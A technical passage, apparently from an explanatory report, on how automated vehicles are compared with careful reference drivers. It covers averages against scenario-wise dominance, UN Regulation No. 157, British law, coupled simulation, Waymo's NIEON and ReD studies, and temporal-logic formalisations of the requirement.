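The argument for approving the vehicle in the example is that it would prevent more collisions than it would cause. Refusing approval would avoid the five violations but allow the 35 collisions that only the vehicle avoids. The violations also don't show that the vehicle drives poorly, because the reference driver would have 35 violations if it were judged against the vehicle. Koopman and Widen reject this reasoning as a sufficient basis for approval, but they cite a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves for the argument that vehicles only 10% safer than human drivers should already be on the road.

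The case against is that a careful driver would not have harmed the people hurt in the five violations, while the benefits go mostly to other people. Courts don't offset harm to some people against benefits to others. Koopman and Widen write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They give the example of a technology that halves road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept it, even though it would have a positive risk balance.

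Regulators could also require the vehicle to be no worse on average for any group of road users. This is stricter than a single overall average, because fewer deaths among car occupants could not offset more deaths among cyclists. It is weaker than scenario-wise dominance on collisions, because the vehicle could hit some cyclists whom a careful driver would have missed, provided it missed at least as many other cyclists whom that driver would have hit. According to Koopman and Widen, a European expert report recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face an increased risk of harm, even if total harm falls.

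Engineers can also learn things from violations that they can't learn from an average. The reference driver avoided a crash in each of the five violations, so we know those crashes were avoidable, while those in the 60 scenarios where both drivers crash may not have been. If all five violations involve the same kind of junction, they probably have a common cause that the manufacturer can fix. They mean much less if the reference driver avoided the other car by only 10 centimetres in each, because the missing absolute value in a formula in the previous section moved the boundary between a miss and a collision by about 40 centimetres.

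It therefore makes sense to require a better average than the reference driver's and to investigate every violation, giving most weight to those that share a cause or that the reference driver avoids by a wide margin. Automatically refusing approval after a single violation would be hard to justify when the reference driver's own limits are so uncertain. Under Regulation No. 157, however, a good average doesn't excuse a preventable collision.

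### Two aims in British law

Section 2 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to draw up safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. Both aims can be read as averages, but they have different baselines. A vehicle that outperformed ordinary traffic could make roads safer while still being less safe than a careful and competent driver. Roads could also become less safe even if automated vehicles matched careful drivers, because people might travel much more.

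The government published draft principles for consultation on 17 June 2026. *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes to set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers. Because these drivers are safer than average, the government expects that meeting the first aim will also achieve the second. The draft principles also tell manufacturers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

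The consultation cites research by Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, which reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The government takes this as evidence that current vehicles outperform the average driver, but it decided against a numerical target. Early British fleets would be too small to show whether they had met one, and collision statistics are available only after the vehicles are in use. Examiners would instead assess behaviour, such as how well a vehicle anticipates hazards and interacts with other road users.

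Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that a vehicle that meets careful-and-competent performance requirements achieves a positive risk balance, which national collision statistics could not establish before deployment. This would follow if the requirements guaranteed dominance on severity, but good behaviour scores don't guarantee that.

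Even dominance is enough only if both drivers encounter the same scenarios equally often, and a vehicle's own behaviour affects what it encounters. Suppose a vehicle collides in 65 of 100 difficult scenarios and a careful driver collides in 95, including all of those 65, so the vehicle dominates. If its hesitant driving got it into each of these scenarios 1.5 times as often, it would have more collisions over the same distance, 97.5 against 95. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet of driverless taxis that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, with the driver behind at fault every time. A test that starts when the other car is already too close would not show that the taxis get into this situation more often.

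### Two competent drivers may each avoid what the other does not

An average lets us compare any two drivers, but dominance is only a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of drivers and leaves others unranked. For example, neither of the two official drivers in Regulation No. 157 dominates the other. In the standard cut-in with an initial gap of 10 metres, only model 2's driver avoids the collision. In a cut-out at 130 km/h that reveals a stationary obstacle 141 metres ahead, only model 1's driver stops in time. An automated vehicle that drove exactly like one of them would therefore fail a test against the other.

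Even within one type of manoeuvre, a driver that is safer overall can crash where another would not. Ciuffo and colleagues simulated cut-ins with a Japanese driver model and with a driver following Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances. At 60 km/h, with the other car 50 km/h slower, the rule-following driver did far better overall, but it crashed in a few cut-ins where the Japanese driver avoided a crash. In those cases the Japanese driver didn't brake and had already passed when the other car came across, while the rule-following driver braked and was still in the way.

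They proposed counting a scenario as unpreventable only if both drivers collide in it. An automated vehicle then has to dominate every reference driver at once:

a(s) ≤ min(r₁(s), r₂(s), …, rₙ(s)) for every scenario s

In each scenario, the vehicle has to match whichever reference driver does best, so adding a driver to the list can make the requirement stricter but never looser. With the two official drivers, the vehicle would have to cope with an initial gap of about 8 metres in the standard cut-in and 138 metres in the cut-out at 130 km/h. Neither official driver can do both, but a vehicle could if it reacted as early as model 2's driver and braked as hard as model 1's. By the same hand calculation, it would need only about 7.8 metres in the cut-in and 124 metres in the cut-out.

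With other reference drivers, the combined requirement may be impossible to meet. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the middle of the lane, too close for any car to stop. One reference driver always swerves left and the other always swerves right. Only the driver who swerves right misses the pedestrian in a scenario where he then steps left, and only the driver who swerves left misses him in a scenario where he steps right. Both scenarios are preventable by the combined standard, but they look identical until it is too late to choose. Only a vehicle that could predict the pedestrian's step would be sure to avoid both collisions.

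The opposite rule would count a scenario as preventable only if every reference driver avoids the collision. It replaces the minimum in the formula with a maximum, so adding a driver can make the rule more lenient but never stricter. Letting the manufacturer choose one reference driver falls between these two rules in strictness. Regulation No. 157 comes close to this by letting manufacturers take guidance from either model.

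### When the drivers are random

Real drivers don't respond the same way every time. In *Towards Modeling Driver Performance Within Crash-Relevant Scenarios as Virtual Reference*, Weber, Eckstein and colleagues designed a reference driver whose choice of reaction, reaction time and strength of response can vary within one scenario. They set its parameters from a driving simulator study in which 24 people faced a vehicle crossing from the right. In simulations of that scenario, the model crashed about as often as the participants had.

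When the reference driver's behavior is random, a collision can be more or less preventable. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) simulates the same scenario repeatedly to estimate the probability that a skilled and attentive driver collides. One of its two approaches then finds the scenarios in which the probability of avoiding the collision is above a chosen threshold.

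A pass-or-fail rule based on such a threshold would impose very different requirements on either side of it. Suppose the threshold is 50%. If the reference driver collides 40% of the time, the scenario counts as preventable and the automated vehicle must never collide in it. If the reference driver collides 60% of the time, the scenario counts as unpreventable and the vehicle may collide every time. Dominance in collision probability has no such jump, because it allows the vehicle to collide up to 40% of the time in the first case and up to 60% in the second.

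But equal probabilities don't show whether the two drivers fail in the same runs. Suppose each collides in 10% of runs of one scenario. Over 1,000 pairs of runs, all three of these results are possible:

| | Drivers fail together | Drivers fail independently | Drivers never fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both avoid the collision | 900 | 810 | 800 |
| Only the vehicle collides | 0 | 90 | 100 |
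| Only the reference driver collides | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Both collide | 100 | 10 | 0 |

In general, the probability that only the vehicle collides can lie anywhere between max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q). Its value depends on how the modeller pairs the randomness of the two drivers.

Sometimes shared conditions determine which runs to pair. If the collisions happen because the road is icy in 10% of runs, both drivers meet the ice and collide in the same runs. But if the vehicle fails because of noise in its radar and the reference driver because of an occasional slow reaction, nothing determines which slow reaction to pair with which burst of noise. If we draw them independently, a reference driver compared with an exact copy of itself would also produce about 90 "violations" per 1,000 pairs. Counting violations run by run therefore makes little sense when the randomness affects only one driver,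 and it is better to compare the collision probabilities.

Randomness in the surroundings needs to be treated differently. Suppose that in one kind of cut-in, the vehicle collides whenever the road is icy and the reference driver collides whenever the sun is low. Each condition occurs in 10% of cases, and they never occur together. If ice and sun are left to chance within one scenario, the two collision probabilities are equal and the vehicle passes. If icy cut-ins are a separate scenario, the vehicle fails it, because it collides in every run and the reference driver never does.

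The level of detail in the scenarios therefore determines how strict the comparison is. De Gelder and Op den Camp estimate the reference driver's performance both for specific scenarios and for a whole type, such as all cut-ins. In the extreme case, an entire hour of traffic is a single random scenario, and dominance in collision probability requires only that the vehicle be no more likely than the reference driver to have a collision in that hour. This compares averages, so the vehicle in the icy cut-ins could pass by doing better elsewhere.

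## How are two drivers put through the same scenario?

Engineers get the pair of outcomes for each scenario from *coupled simulation*, in which they run the automated vehicle and the reference driver separately through the same scenario and hold everything else equal. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the starting state, meaning the position, speed and direction of every road user, the road surface, the weather and the traffic lights.
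2. Fix what the other road users do, either as set paths or as rules of behaviour.
3. Give both drivers the same car, with the same mass, tyres, brakes and steering.
4. Fix the random draws, such as the moment when a pedestrian steps off the kerb.
5. Run the automated vehicle's software through the scenario, reset everything, and run the reference driver.
6. Compare the outcomes: whether each driver collided, how fast, and with what risk of injury.

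A computer produces random numbers in a sequence. If one run uses an extra number, perhaps because a cyclist appears only in that run, every later draw shifts by one place, and the two drivers meet different traffic for reasons unrelated to their driving. Programmers avoid this by giving each road user a separate sequence. Using the same draws for both drivers also reduces the sampling error when comparing many pairs of runs. Sharing draws doesn't help with randomness inside a driver, such as a variable reaction time.

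### Taking the original driver out of a recording

Many scenarios come from recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, in which a driver has already reacted. Suppose a recording shows the standard cut-in with an initial gap of 10 metres. The person behind began braking at 6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds and matched the other car's speed at about 1.5 seconds, with 4.1 metres still between them. (This ignores the time that brakes take to build up.) The driver in performance model 1 starts to brake only after 1.525 seconds. If an engineer let the model take over the recorded car at that moment, the danger would already have passed, and the test would wrongly attribute the person's success to the model. Without the person's braking, the model needs an initial gap of 12.1 metres to avoid a collision, so it would have collided.

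The engineer therefore finds when the evasive action began, deletes the car's recorded movement from then on, and has the car continue as before, usually at a constant speed in its lane. The substitute driver observes the situation from before that moment and acts once its own response time has passed. Any comparison of driver models with people in recorded near-crashes, such as the one by Olleja and colleagues, has to deal with this problem.

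Deciding when evasive action begins takes judgement. A person who lifts off the accelerator because a car in the next lane looks unsteady may be driving carefully or may already be evading. A numerical threshold makes the choice repeatable. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues counted braking harder than 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) or turning faster than 8.3 degrees per second as urgent evasive action by the automated vehicle. By that threshold, the driver in performance model 2 takes no evasive action in the standard cut-in if the initial gap is at least 8.9 metres, because comfortable braking at 4 m/s² is enough.

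### The causal question

Replacing the driver in a recording is a way to ask whether the collision would have happened with somebody else at the wheel. Let *d* be the driver and *u* the background conditions, which include everything relevant that the driver doesn't influence. The outcome is then f(d, u), which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Causal theorists answer such questions in three steps, which they call abduction, action and prediction:

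- infer *u* from the record of what happened;
- replace *d* with the new driver *d′* and leave *u* alone;
- work out f(d′, u).

If fresh conditions were drawn in place of the first step, they would not match the conditions in which people actually crashed. Suppose that 10% of cut-ins happen on ice, and that the original drivers collide in half of the icy ones and 5% of the dry ones. Then 53% of the recorded collisions happen on ice. A reference driver tested on fresh conditions would meet ice in only 10% of runs, and so would look much better than it would in the situations that led to those collisions.

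The record rarely settles *u* completely. If several sets of conditions fit it, the answer is a probability:

P(collision with d′ | record) = sum over u of P(u | record) × f(d′, u)

Suppose witnesses and skid marks show only that the initial gap in a standard cut-in was between 10 and 14 metres, with every value equally likely. The driver in performance model 1 then has a 53% probability of colliding. Scanlon and colleagues used a single reconstruction of each crash, although some crashes were better documented than others, and they acknowledge that a probabilistic reconstruction might represent a crash better.

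Nobody can directly check the prediction about the second driver, because that driver was never there. A simulation can reproduce the recorded run perfectly and still be wrong about the second driver, particularly if the other people on the road would have behaved differently.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

The simplest way to give both drivers the same traffic is to replay a recording. Every other road user follows its recorded path whatever the driver under test does. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, that set paths are simple but make for unrealistic driving.

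A third car could be added to the standard cut-in, following 15 metres behind the car under test at the same 60 km/h. In the recording, the original driver changed lanes and the following car never had to slow down. If a substitute driver stays in the lane and brakes at 6 m/s² to 40 km/h, the replayed car won't respond and will hit the substitute from behind about three seconds after the braking begins, although a real driver in the following car would almost certainly have braked.

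A replay keeps the other road users' movements fixed, which is right only if the original driver didn't influence them. That is a fair assumption when another driver runs a red light without looking, and for the last second or two before most impacts. It becomes less reasonable the longer the run lasts and the more the substitute driver's path differs from the original driver's.

Reactive traffic follows rules instead of recorded paths. Wang and colleagues describe car-following models, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, in which a simulated car adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead, and lane-changing models, in which it can also overtake. The rules are the same for both drivers, but the resulting traffic may differ. Suppose a car in the next lane cuts in only if the gap behind it is at least 8 metres. An automated vehicle that keeps its speed closes the gap, so the car stays in its lane,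 while a reference driver who eases off leaves room and then has to deal with a cut-in.

The comparison is still well defined, and unlike a replay, it captures how good drivers influence what happens around them. But the result is only as credible as the rules that govern the simulated drivers. If those drivers always make way, an automated vehicle that forces its way into gaps will never collide, so the simulation won't reveal that fault.

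A test can also count only collisions that arise from the original conflict. A vehicle that brakes to a stop or moves into the next lane might be hit by someone who had no part in that conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), on a test programme run by the taxi operator Waymo, leaves out these later collisions because estimating them would require a probabilistic model of how other road users behave. This simplifies the comparison, but it favours a driver whose evasive manoeuvres create new dangers.

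### What the reference driver can see

A simulator holds the exact position and speed of everything in the scene. The models in UN Regulation No. 157 use these values directly, which does little harm on a motorway in clear weather. In a city, however, a model that reads positions from the simulator can brake for a pedestrian who is about to walk out from behind a parked van before anyone could have seen him. Collisions that even a careful driver would not have avoided then count as preventable.

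It would be no better to show the reference driver only what the automated vehicle's sensors detect. If the sensors miss a pedestrian in dark clothing, neither driver brakes, both hit him, and the collision counts as unpreventable even though the sensors failed. It is fairest to give the reference driver the view a person would have from the driver's seat, and to let the automated vehicle use its own sensors. A roof sensor may have a clear view over the parked van, which is a fair advantage for the automated vehicle.

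### Where the comparison starts

Suppose the automated vehicle passes the van at 60 km/h and the pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead. The vehicle starts braking 1 second later, at 8 m/s², and hits him at 43 km/h. If the comparison begins when he appears, the reference driver takes over at 60 km/h. With the same response time and brakes, the reference driver also hits him at 43 km/h, so the collision counts as unpreventable.

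But a careful driver might have slowed to 40 km/h before passing the van. From that speed the car stops in 18.8 metres, 6 metres short of the pedestrian, so the same collision counts as a violation if the comparison begins 100 metres before the van. A late start leaves out whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly or staying further back. Perversely, it also means that more of the automated vehicle's collisions count as unpreventable the faster it drives and the closer it follows.

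Starting the scenario earlier creates a different problem, because two drivers who approach a junction at slightly different speeds may not both be there when a car runs the red light. From 200 metres away, a driver at 20 m/s arrives after 10 seconds and one at 18 m/s after 11.1 seconds. The crossing car needs only about a second to clear the lane, so the slower driver may avoid a collision purely by luck. If the crossing car had come a second later, the faster driver would have avoided it instead.

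In their 2022 study, Scanlon and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the timing. They let Waymo's driving system, the Waymo Driver, approach the junction at whatever speed it would normally choose, then aligned its path with the other party's so that the two still met. They took the crashes and the alignment method from *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, a 2021 study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. The 2022 study added a reference driver, which took over only once the conflict had begun and so started with the Waymo Driver's speed and position.

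In one crash, starting the reference driver at the Waymo Driver's speed gave it a worse result than the original human driver. The human had been travelling just below the speed limit when another car turned left across the road. The Waymo Driver's speed was exactly the limit, and from there the reference driver couldn't slow below the human's impact speed in time. The estimated risk of serious injury was slightly higher than in the real crash.

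### Waymo's attentive driver

The reference driver in both of Waymo's 2022 studies is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It is never drunk, tired or distracted, and always looks at the danger. Scanlon and colleagues say that no such driver exists, since everyone looks away from the road at times.

NIEON has no fixed reaction time. As *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains, real traffic often lacks a clear moment at which to start the clock. A car that drifts towards the lane line might be wandering or might be changing lanes. Waymo's model therefore treats a response as a change of belief. The driver begins with an expectation, for example that the other car will stay in its lane, and gives it up as surprising evidence accumulates. For each type of scenario, Waymo defines the expectation, the surprising alternative, the moment when the evidence begins (T₁)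 and the moment when it is complete (T₂). The response time then follows a straight line fitted to crashes and near-crashes of drivers who were looking at the road:

response time = intercept + slope × (T₂ − T₁)

The reference driver responds quickly to a sudden swerve, which has a short ramp-up time (T₂ − T₁), and late to a slow drift. People mark T₁ and T₂ by hand using written rules, so some judgement remains. Waymo sets how strict the test is by raising or lowering the intercept, which makes the driver slower or faster to respond.

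Once NIEON responds, its deceleration rises at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². In the standard cut-in, it would use up 2.6 metres of the gap while braking, compared with 3.6 metres for performance model 1 and 3.8 for performance model 2. It would therefore need a smaller initial gap than model 1 if it began braking within 1.7 seconds of the first sideways movement, and a smaller gap than model 2 if it began within about 1 second.

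Unlike those two models, NIEON can also steer. The simulation tries braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right. It rejects any swerve that leaves the road or hits a fixed object, then keeps the best outcome. This is the same as requiring the automated vehicle to match three reference drivers at once, so NIEON is a stricter standard than a real attentive driver with the same reflexes, who has to choose a direction without knowing how it will turn out.

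### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues began with all 107 fatal collisions recorded from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran its taxi service. They obtained documents for 92 of them, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 without knowing who would use the results or for what. They then excluded crashes that involved unsuitable vehicles, roads that had changed or roads with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72. The Waymo Driver could take the place of 91 road users in these crashes, of whom 52 had started the conflict and 39 had to respond to it.

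In simulation, the automated vehicle started none of the 52 conflicts. In 3 of the other 39 cases, a car struck it from behind, which the study treated as unavoidable. It avoided 20 of the remaining 36 without an urgent manoeuvre. That left 16 conflicts in which to compare its evasive action with NIEON's.

| | NIEON avoids the collision | NIEON collides |
|---|---|---|
| **Waymo Driver avoids the collision** | 10 | 2 |
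| **Waymo Driver collides** | 0 | 4 |

There were no violations, so the Waymo Driver met the strictest definition in the previous section, dominance on severity, in this small set of 16 conflicts. NIEON collided in six of them, each time with a vehicle that had turned left across its path, and in three of the six NIEON had not begun to respond before the impact. The Waymo Driver had a lower risk of serious injury in all six, mainly because it responded earlier. Over the 16 conflicts, the Waymo Driver removed 93% of the serious injury risk in the original crashes, and NIEON removed 84%.

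Two cases account for the difference in collisions. How the cases were selected matters even more. All were crashes between human road users or involving a single human driver, so the set contains situations that people handle badly. A violation is most likely where people cope easily but the automated vehicle has a weakness, and such situations seldom appear in records of fatal human crashes. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that automated vehicles may have their own kinds of conflict, and that finding these requires other tests.

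NIEON also benefited from the Waymo Driver's earlier driving, which by itself prevented 20 of the 36 collisions, more than either driver's evasive action did. The study can't show whether a careful person would have prevented more or fewer than 20 this way.

All four authors worked at Waymo, which also supplied the simulator, the reference driver and the vehicle software. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) republished the study under the same title in April through SAE, an engineering society. The figures are unchanged from 2022, so they don't measure Waymo's current software.

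### Thirteen thousand test scenarios

Waymo also uses NIEON to help decide whether new software is ready for use without a human driver. Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, describe the programme before the company began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. It had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% with a pedestrian or cyclist and 52% with another vehicle. Engineers built them from crash records, Waymo's own driving data and staged encounters on a test track. In one staged encounter, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

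The scenarios were sorted into 35 groups by type of conflict. The Waymo Driver had to have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON in each group, in all vehicle scenarios combined, and in all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. An event counted as serious if the estimated probability of a serious injury was at least 5% between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. NIEON responded faster in the scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, so the standard there was higher.

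A success elsewhere in a group can offset a violation, as with the averages for each group of road users in the previous section. Kusano and colleagues argue that beating NIEON in every scenario isn't feasible, partly because NIEON always gets the best of its three manoeuvres. They don't weight the scenarios by how often each occurs in traffic, so the totals can't be used to estimate a crash rate.

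The Waymo Driver met the criterion for both collisions and serious injuries. Waymo (2022) summed up the result as "either comparable or better performance than NIEON". Neither account gives the number of collisions for either driver, so outsiders can't tell by how much the Waymo Driver passed or count the violations.

Narrow passes would matter because the simulator doesn't give exactly the same result every time, since messages between software modules can arrive in a different order. Kusano and colleagues repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software. In 95% of comparisons, a group's collision score changed by up to 1.5% of its scenarios, which is five or six scenarios in an average group (13,000 scenarios split into 35 groups). To check the simulator against reality, they also ran about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft mannequins, and required the simulation to produce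 at least as many collisions as the track.

Waymo's engineers had the starting-point problem here too. One new software release braked earlier and harder for a crossing pedestrian, where the previous release had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions in that group. But the change also altered when NIEON began its evasive manoeuvres, so the standard shifted along with the vehicle it was supposed to measure, and compared with NIEON there was only one more collision. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and left the tests unchanged.

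### A reference driver that decides for itself

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD, for "Reference Driver", developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD determines when to respond and which manoeuvre to make, without anyone marking the start of a conflict by hand. According to Waymo, it can also model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. Unlike NIEON, a reference driver with that ability could take over well before the danger appears.

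In the model described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), the simulated driver doesn't know the exact distance and speed of the car ahead and has to infer them from how large the car looks and how fast it appears to grow. For a car 1.9 metres wide and a closing speed of 20 km/h, the visual angle grows by about 0.4 degrees per second at 40 metres and 6 degrees per second at 10 metres. The driver doesn't notice growth below a certain threshold. The driver also imagines several ways in which the other vehicle might continue, favouring those that obey the rules of the road. If the current plan looks increasingly likely to end badly, evidence against it builds up until the driver makes a new one.

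In one simulated run, two cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front braked hard. The model took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to gather enough evidence for a new plan and 0.2 seconds to move from the accelerator to the brake. The simulation produced this total response time of 1.4 seconds, whereas performance model 1 uses a preset evaluation time and delay.

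Schumann and colleagues fitted the model by hand to human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, and then tested it with the same settings at a junction. For each of three variants of the oncoming-car conflict, they compared 64 simulated runs with 21 or 22 people in a driving simulator. When the car crossed at a steep or a shallow angle, most people steered around it, and so did the model. At the angle in between, where there was no obvious way to avoid a collision, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, the figure fell to 51.6%.

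This is good evidence that the model behaves like a person, but not that it behaves like a careful and competent one. Under the 50% threshold from the previous section, the variant in between would count as unpreventable. Imitating human limits faithfully lowers the standard in the situations where people do worst. Whoever defines the reference driver has to decide how much of the human difficulty in finding a way out to include.

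Waymo says it uses ReD to assess its own vehicles, but its announcement gives no results for the Waymo Driver. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence. Outside researchers can therefore run the reference driver through their own scenarios, but they would also need the Waymo Driver's software to repeat Waymo's comparison.

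## Why can a single recorded run fail to settle the comparison?

A recording of an automated vehicle hitting another car proves that a collision happened, but it may not contain enough information to work out whether the reference driver would have avoided it. Computer scientists working on security first developed a precise way to separate requirements that one run can settle from requirements that need several.

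### Sets of runs

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) model a system as the set of all runs it can produce. A *trace property* is a set of allowed runs ("trace" is their word for a run). A system satisfies the property if all its runs are in that set, so an inspector can judge each run on its own. The minimum following distance in United Nations Regulation No. 157 is a trace property. Leaving aside the exception for cut-ins, the allowed runs for a car driving steadily at 60 km/h are those in which the gap to the vehicle ahead never falls below 26.7 metres.

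A *hyperproperty* is a set of allowed sets of runs, so the system's runs pass or fail together. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a computer service that must respond within one second on average. This is a trace property if the average must hold within each run. If it must hold over all runs together, whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Aggregate superiority is a hyperproperty for the same reason.

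One can turn any trace property into a hyperproperty by allowing exactly those sets that contain only allowed runs. The reverse doesn't always work, and scenario-wise dominance is a case where it fails. Take three runs of the standard cut-in with an initial gap of 10 metres:

- the automated vehicle collides;
- the driver from performance model 1 collides;
- the driver from performance model 2 avoids the collision.

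No list of allowed runs can express the requirement, because the vehicle's run is acceptable next to model 1's run but is a violation next to model 2's. The list would have to include the vehicle's run because of the comparison with model 1. It would also have to include model 2's run, which is acceptable next to the run of any vehicle that avoids the collision. But any two runs on the list would be acceptable together, so the list would wrongly allow the vehicle's run next to model 2's.

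### The requirement as a formula

Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, warn that rules referring to a human operator with a certain level of skill, such as a pilot, can be difficult or impossible to formalise. A driver model avoids this problem by replacing the skill with a program, whose runs can then appear in a formula.

Engineers often write requirements for single runs in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". LTL can refer to only one run at a time, so *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) proposed an extension called HyperLTL, in which a formula can name several runs and relate them to each other. In this style, scenario-wise dominance is

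∀π ∀π′: (auto(π) ∧ ref(π′) ∧ same(π, π′)) → (G ¬crash(π′) → G ¬crash(π))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀π ∀π′ | For every run π and every run π′ in the set |
| auto(π) | The automated vehicle is driving in run π |
| ref(π′) | The reference driver is driving in run π′ |
| same(π, π′) | Both runs go through the same scenario |
| ∧ | And |
| → | If the left side is true, then so is the right side |
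| ¬ | Not |
| crash(π) | A collision is happening in run π at the current moment |

The requirement applies to every pair of runs through the same scenario, one by the automated vehicle and one by the reference driver. If the reference driver's run has no collision at any moment, the vehicle's run must have none either.

The formula has the same form as observational determinism, a well-known security requirement that *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) expresses in HyperLTL. Observational determinism requires any two runs of a program with the same public input to have the same public output, so that an outsider can't learn anything about the secret data. Here, the scenario corresponds to the input, and whether a collision occurs corresponds to the output. The security requirement demands equal outputs, but the driving requirement only forbids the vehicle from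 doing worse than the reference driver.

HyperLTL formulas use statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the initial gap is 10 metres". Distances and speeds vary continuously, so HyperSTL is a better fit. It extends signal temporal logic, which handles measured quantities and time limits in seconds. The main change, as *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) defines it, is that a single condition can involve several runs. For two runs π and π′, we can then write "same scenario" as a list of equations, such as initial gap(π) = initial gap(π′). "No collision" becomes G[0,T] (gap(π) > 0), which means the gap stays positive from the start until time T.

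The formula also shows why accident recordings alone are not enough. It covers pairs of runs, so if the set contains no run of the reference driver, there are no pairs to check and the formula is true, even if the set contains a thousand crashes of the automated vehicle.

### When one run is enough

Sometimes the second run adds nothing that the inspector could not calculate. Suppose the reference driver always responds to a given scenario in the same way, and the other road users follow set paths whatever the driver does. The scenario then determines whether the reference driver collides. One can work out in advance which scenarios are preventable, and the requirement becomes

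∀π: (auto(π) ∧ preventable(π)) → G ¬crash(π)

This requirement is an ordinary trace property because it refers to only one run. In the standard cut-in under performance model 1, the vehicle must not collide if the initial gap is more than 12.1 metres. An inspector can read the gap from the recording and give a verdict without simulating anything. The annex to Regulation No. 157 suggests this approach by sorting scenarios into preventable and unpreventable.

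In *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019) describe the same shortcut for a different problem. They wanted to check that small errors in a controller's settings hardly change how long it takes to reach its working range, which normally requires comparing two runs. They note that one run would be enough if the expected times were known in advance, but that these are usually unavailable for complex systems.

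Even with set paths, a recording of a real accident may not contain the whole scenario. Suppose the initial gap in the standard cut-in is 12.5 metres and the automated vehicle never brakes, so it hits the other car after 2.25 seconds. The reference driver from performance model 1 would still be braking at that point, with 0.8 metres left, and would match the other car's speed only after 2.56 seconds. Whether the reference driver would have avoided a crash therefore depends on what the other car would have done in the remaining 0.3 seconds. If it was about to brake hard, the reference driver would have hit it as well. The recording can't show this, because the impact changed the other car's movement. A simulation avoids this problem because its script contains the other car's full path.

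### When the traffic reacts

If other road users respond to the vehicle, the recording can lack much more than the last fraction of a second. Suppose an automated vehicle is closing in on a slower car in the next lane. When it is 9 metres behind, the slower car cuts in, and the vehicle brakes too late and hits it. The reference driver would have approached a little faster and been only 7 metres behind at the moment when the other driver decided whether to change lanes. There are at least two rules by which that driver might have acted:

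| Other driver's rule | What happens to the automated vehicle, 9 metres behind | What happens to the reference driver, 7 metres behind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in whatever the gap | Cut-in, collision | Cut-in, collision | No violation |
| Cut in only if the gap is at least 8 metres | Cut-in, collision | No cut-in, no collision | Violation |

The reference driver here is performance model 2, which needs about 8 metres. Both rules produce identical recordings of the automated vehicle, but the verdicts are opposite, so no method of analysing the recording alone can be right in both cases. The inspector needs information from outside the recording, such as a model of how drivers choose gaps.

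Sogokon and colleagues illustrate the same limitation with a robot that must take the shortest route across a floor. One run is enough to tell whether the robot arrived, but checking whether its route was the shortest also requires knowing the other possible routes.

In a simulator, engineers write the rules for the other drivers and count them as part of the scenario. They can run the reference driver under the same rules, store the result, and then check the automated vehicle one run at a time. The requirement is therefore a hyperproperty only when the record of a run doesn't include enough about the scenario to calculate the reference driver's outcome.

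Reactive traffic also affects how "same scenario" should be defined. When other road users follow set paths, they must be in the same places in both runs at every moment. Under that definition, two runs with reactive traffic would stop matching as soon as another driver responded differently. The condition on the left of the formula would then be false, and the vehicle would pass by default. The definition for reactive traffic should require the same starting states, rules and random draws, but not the same movements.

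### Some careful response, or every careful response?

So far the reference driver has had one response to each scenario. A regulator might prefer to specify a range of careful responses, such as starting to brake between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds after the other car begins to move over. As with several reference drivers, the regulator must then choose between two standards. Under the *strict standard*, the vehicle must avoid the collision if at least one careful response would have avoided it. Under the *lenient standard*, it must avoid the collision only if every careful response would have.

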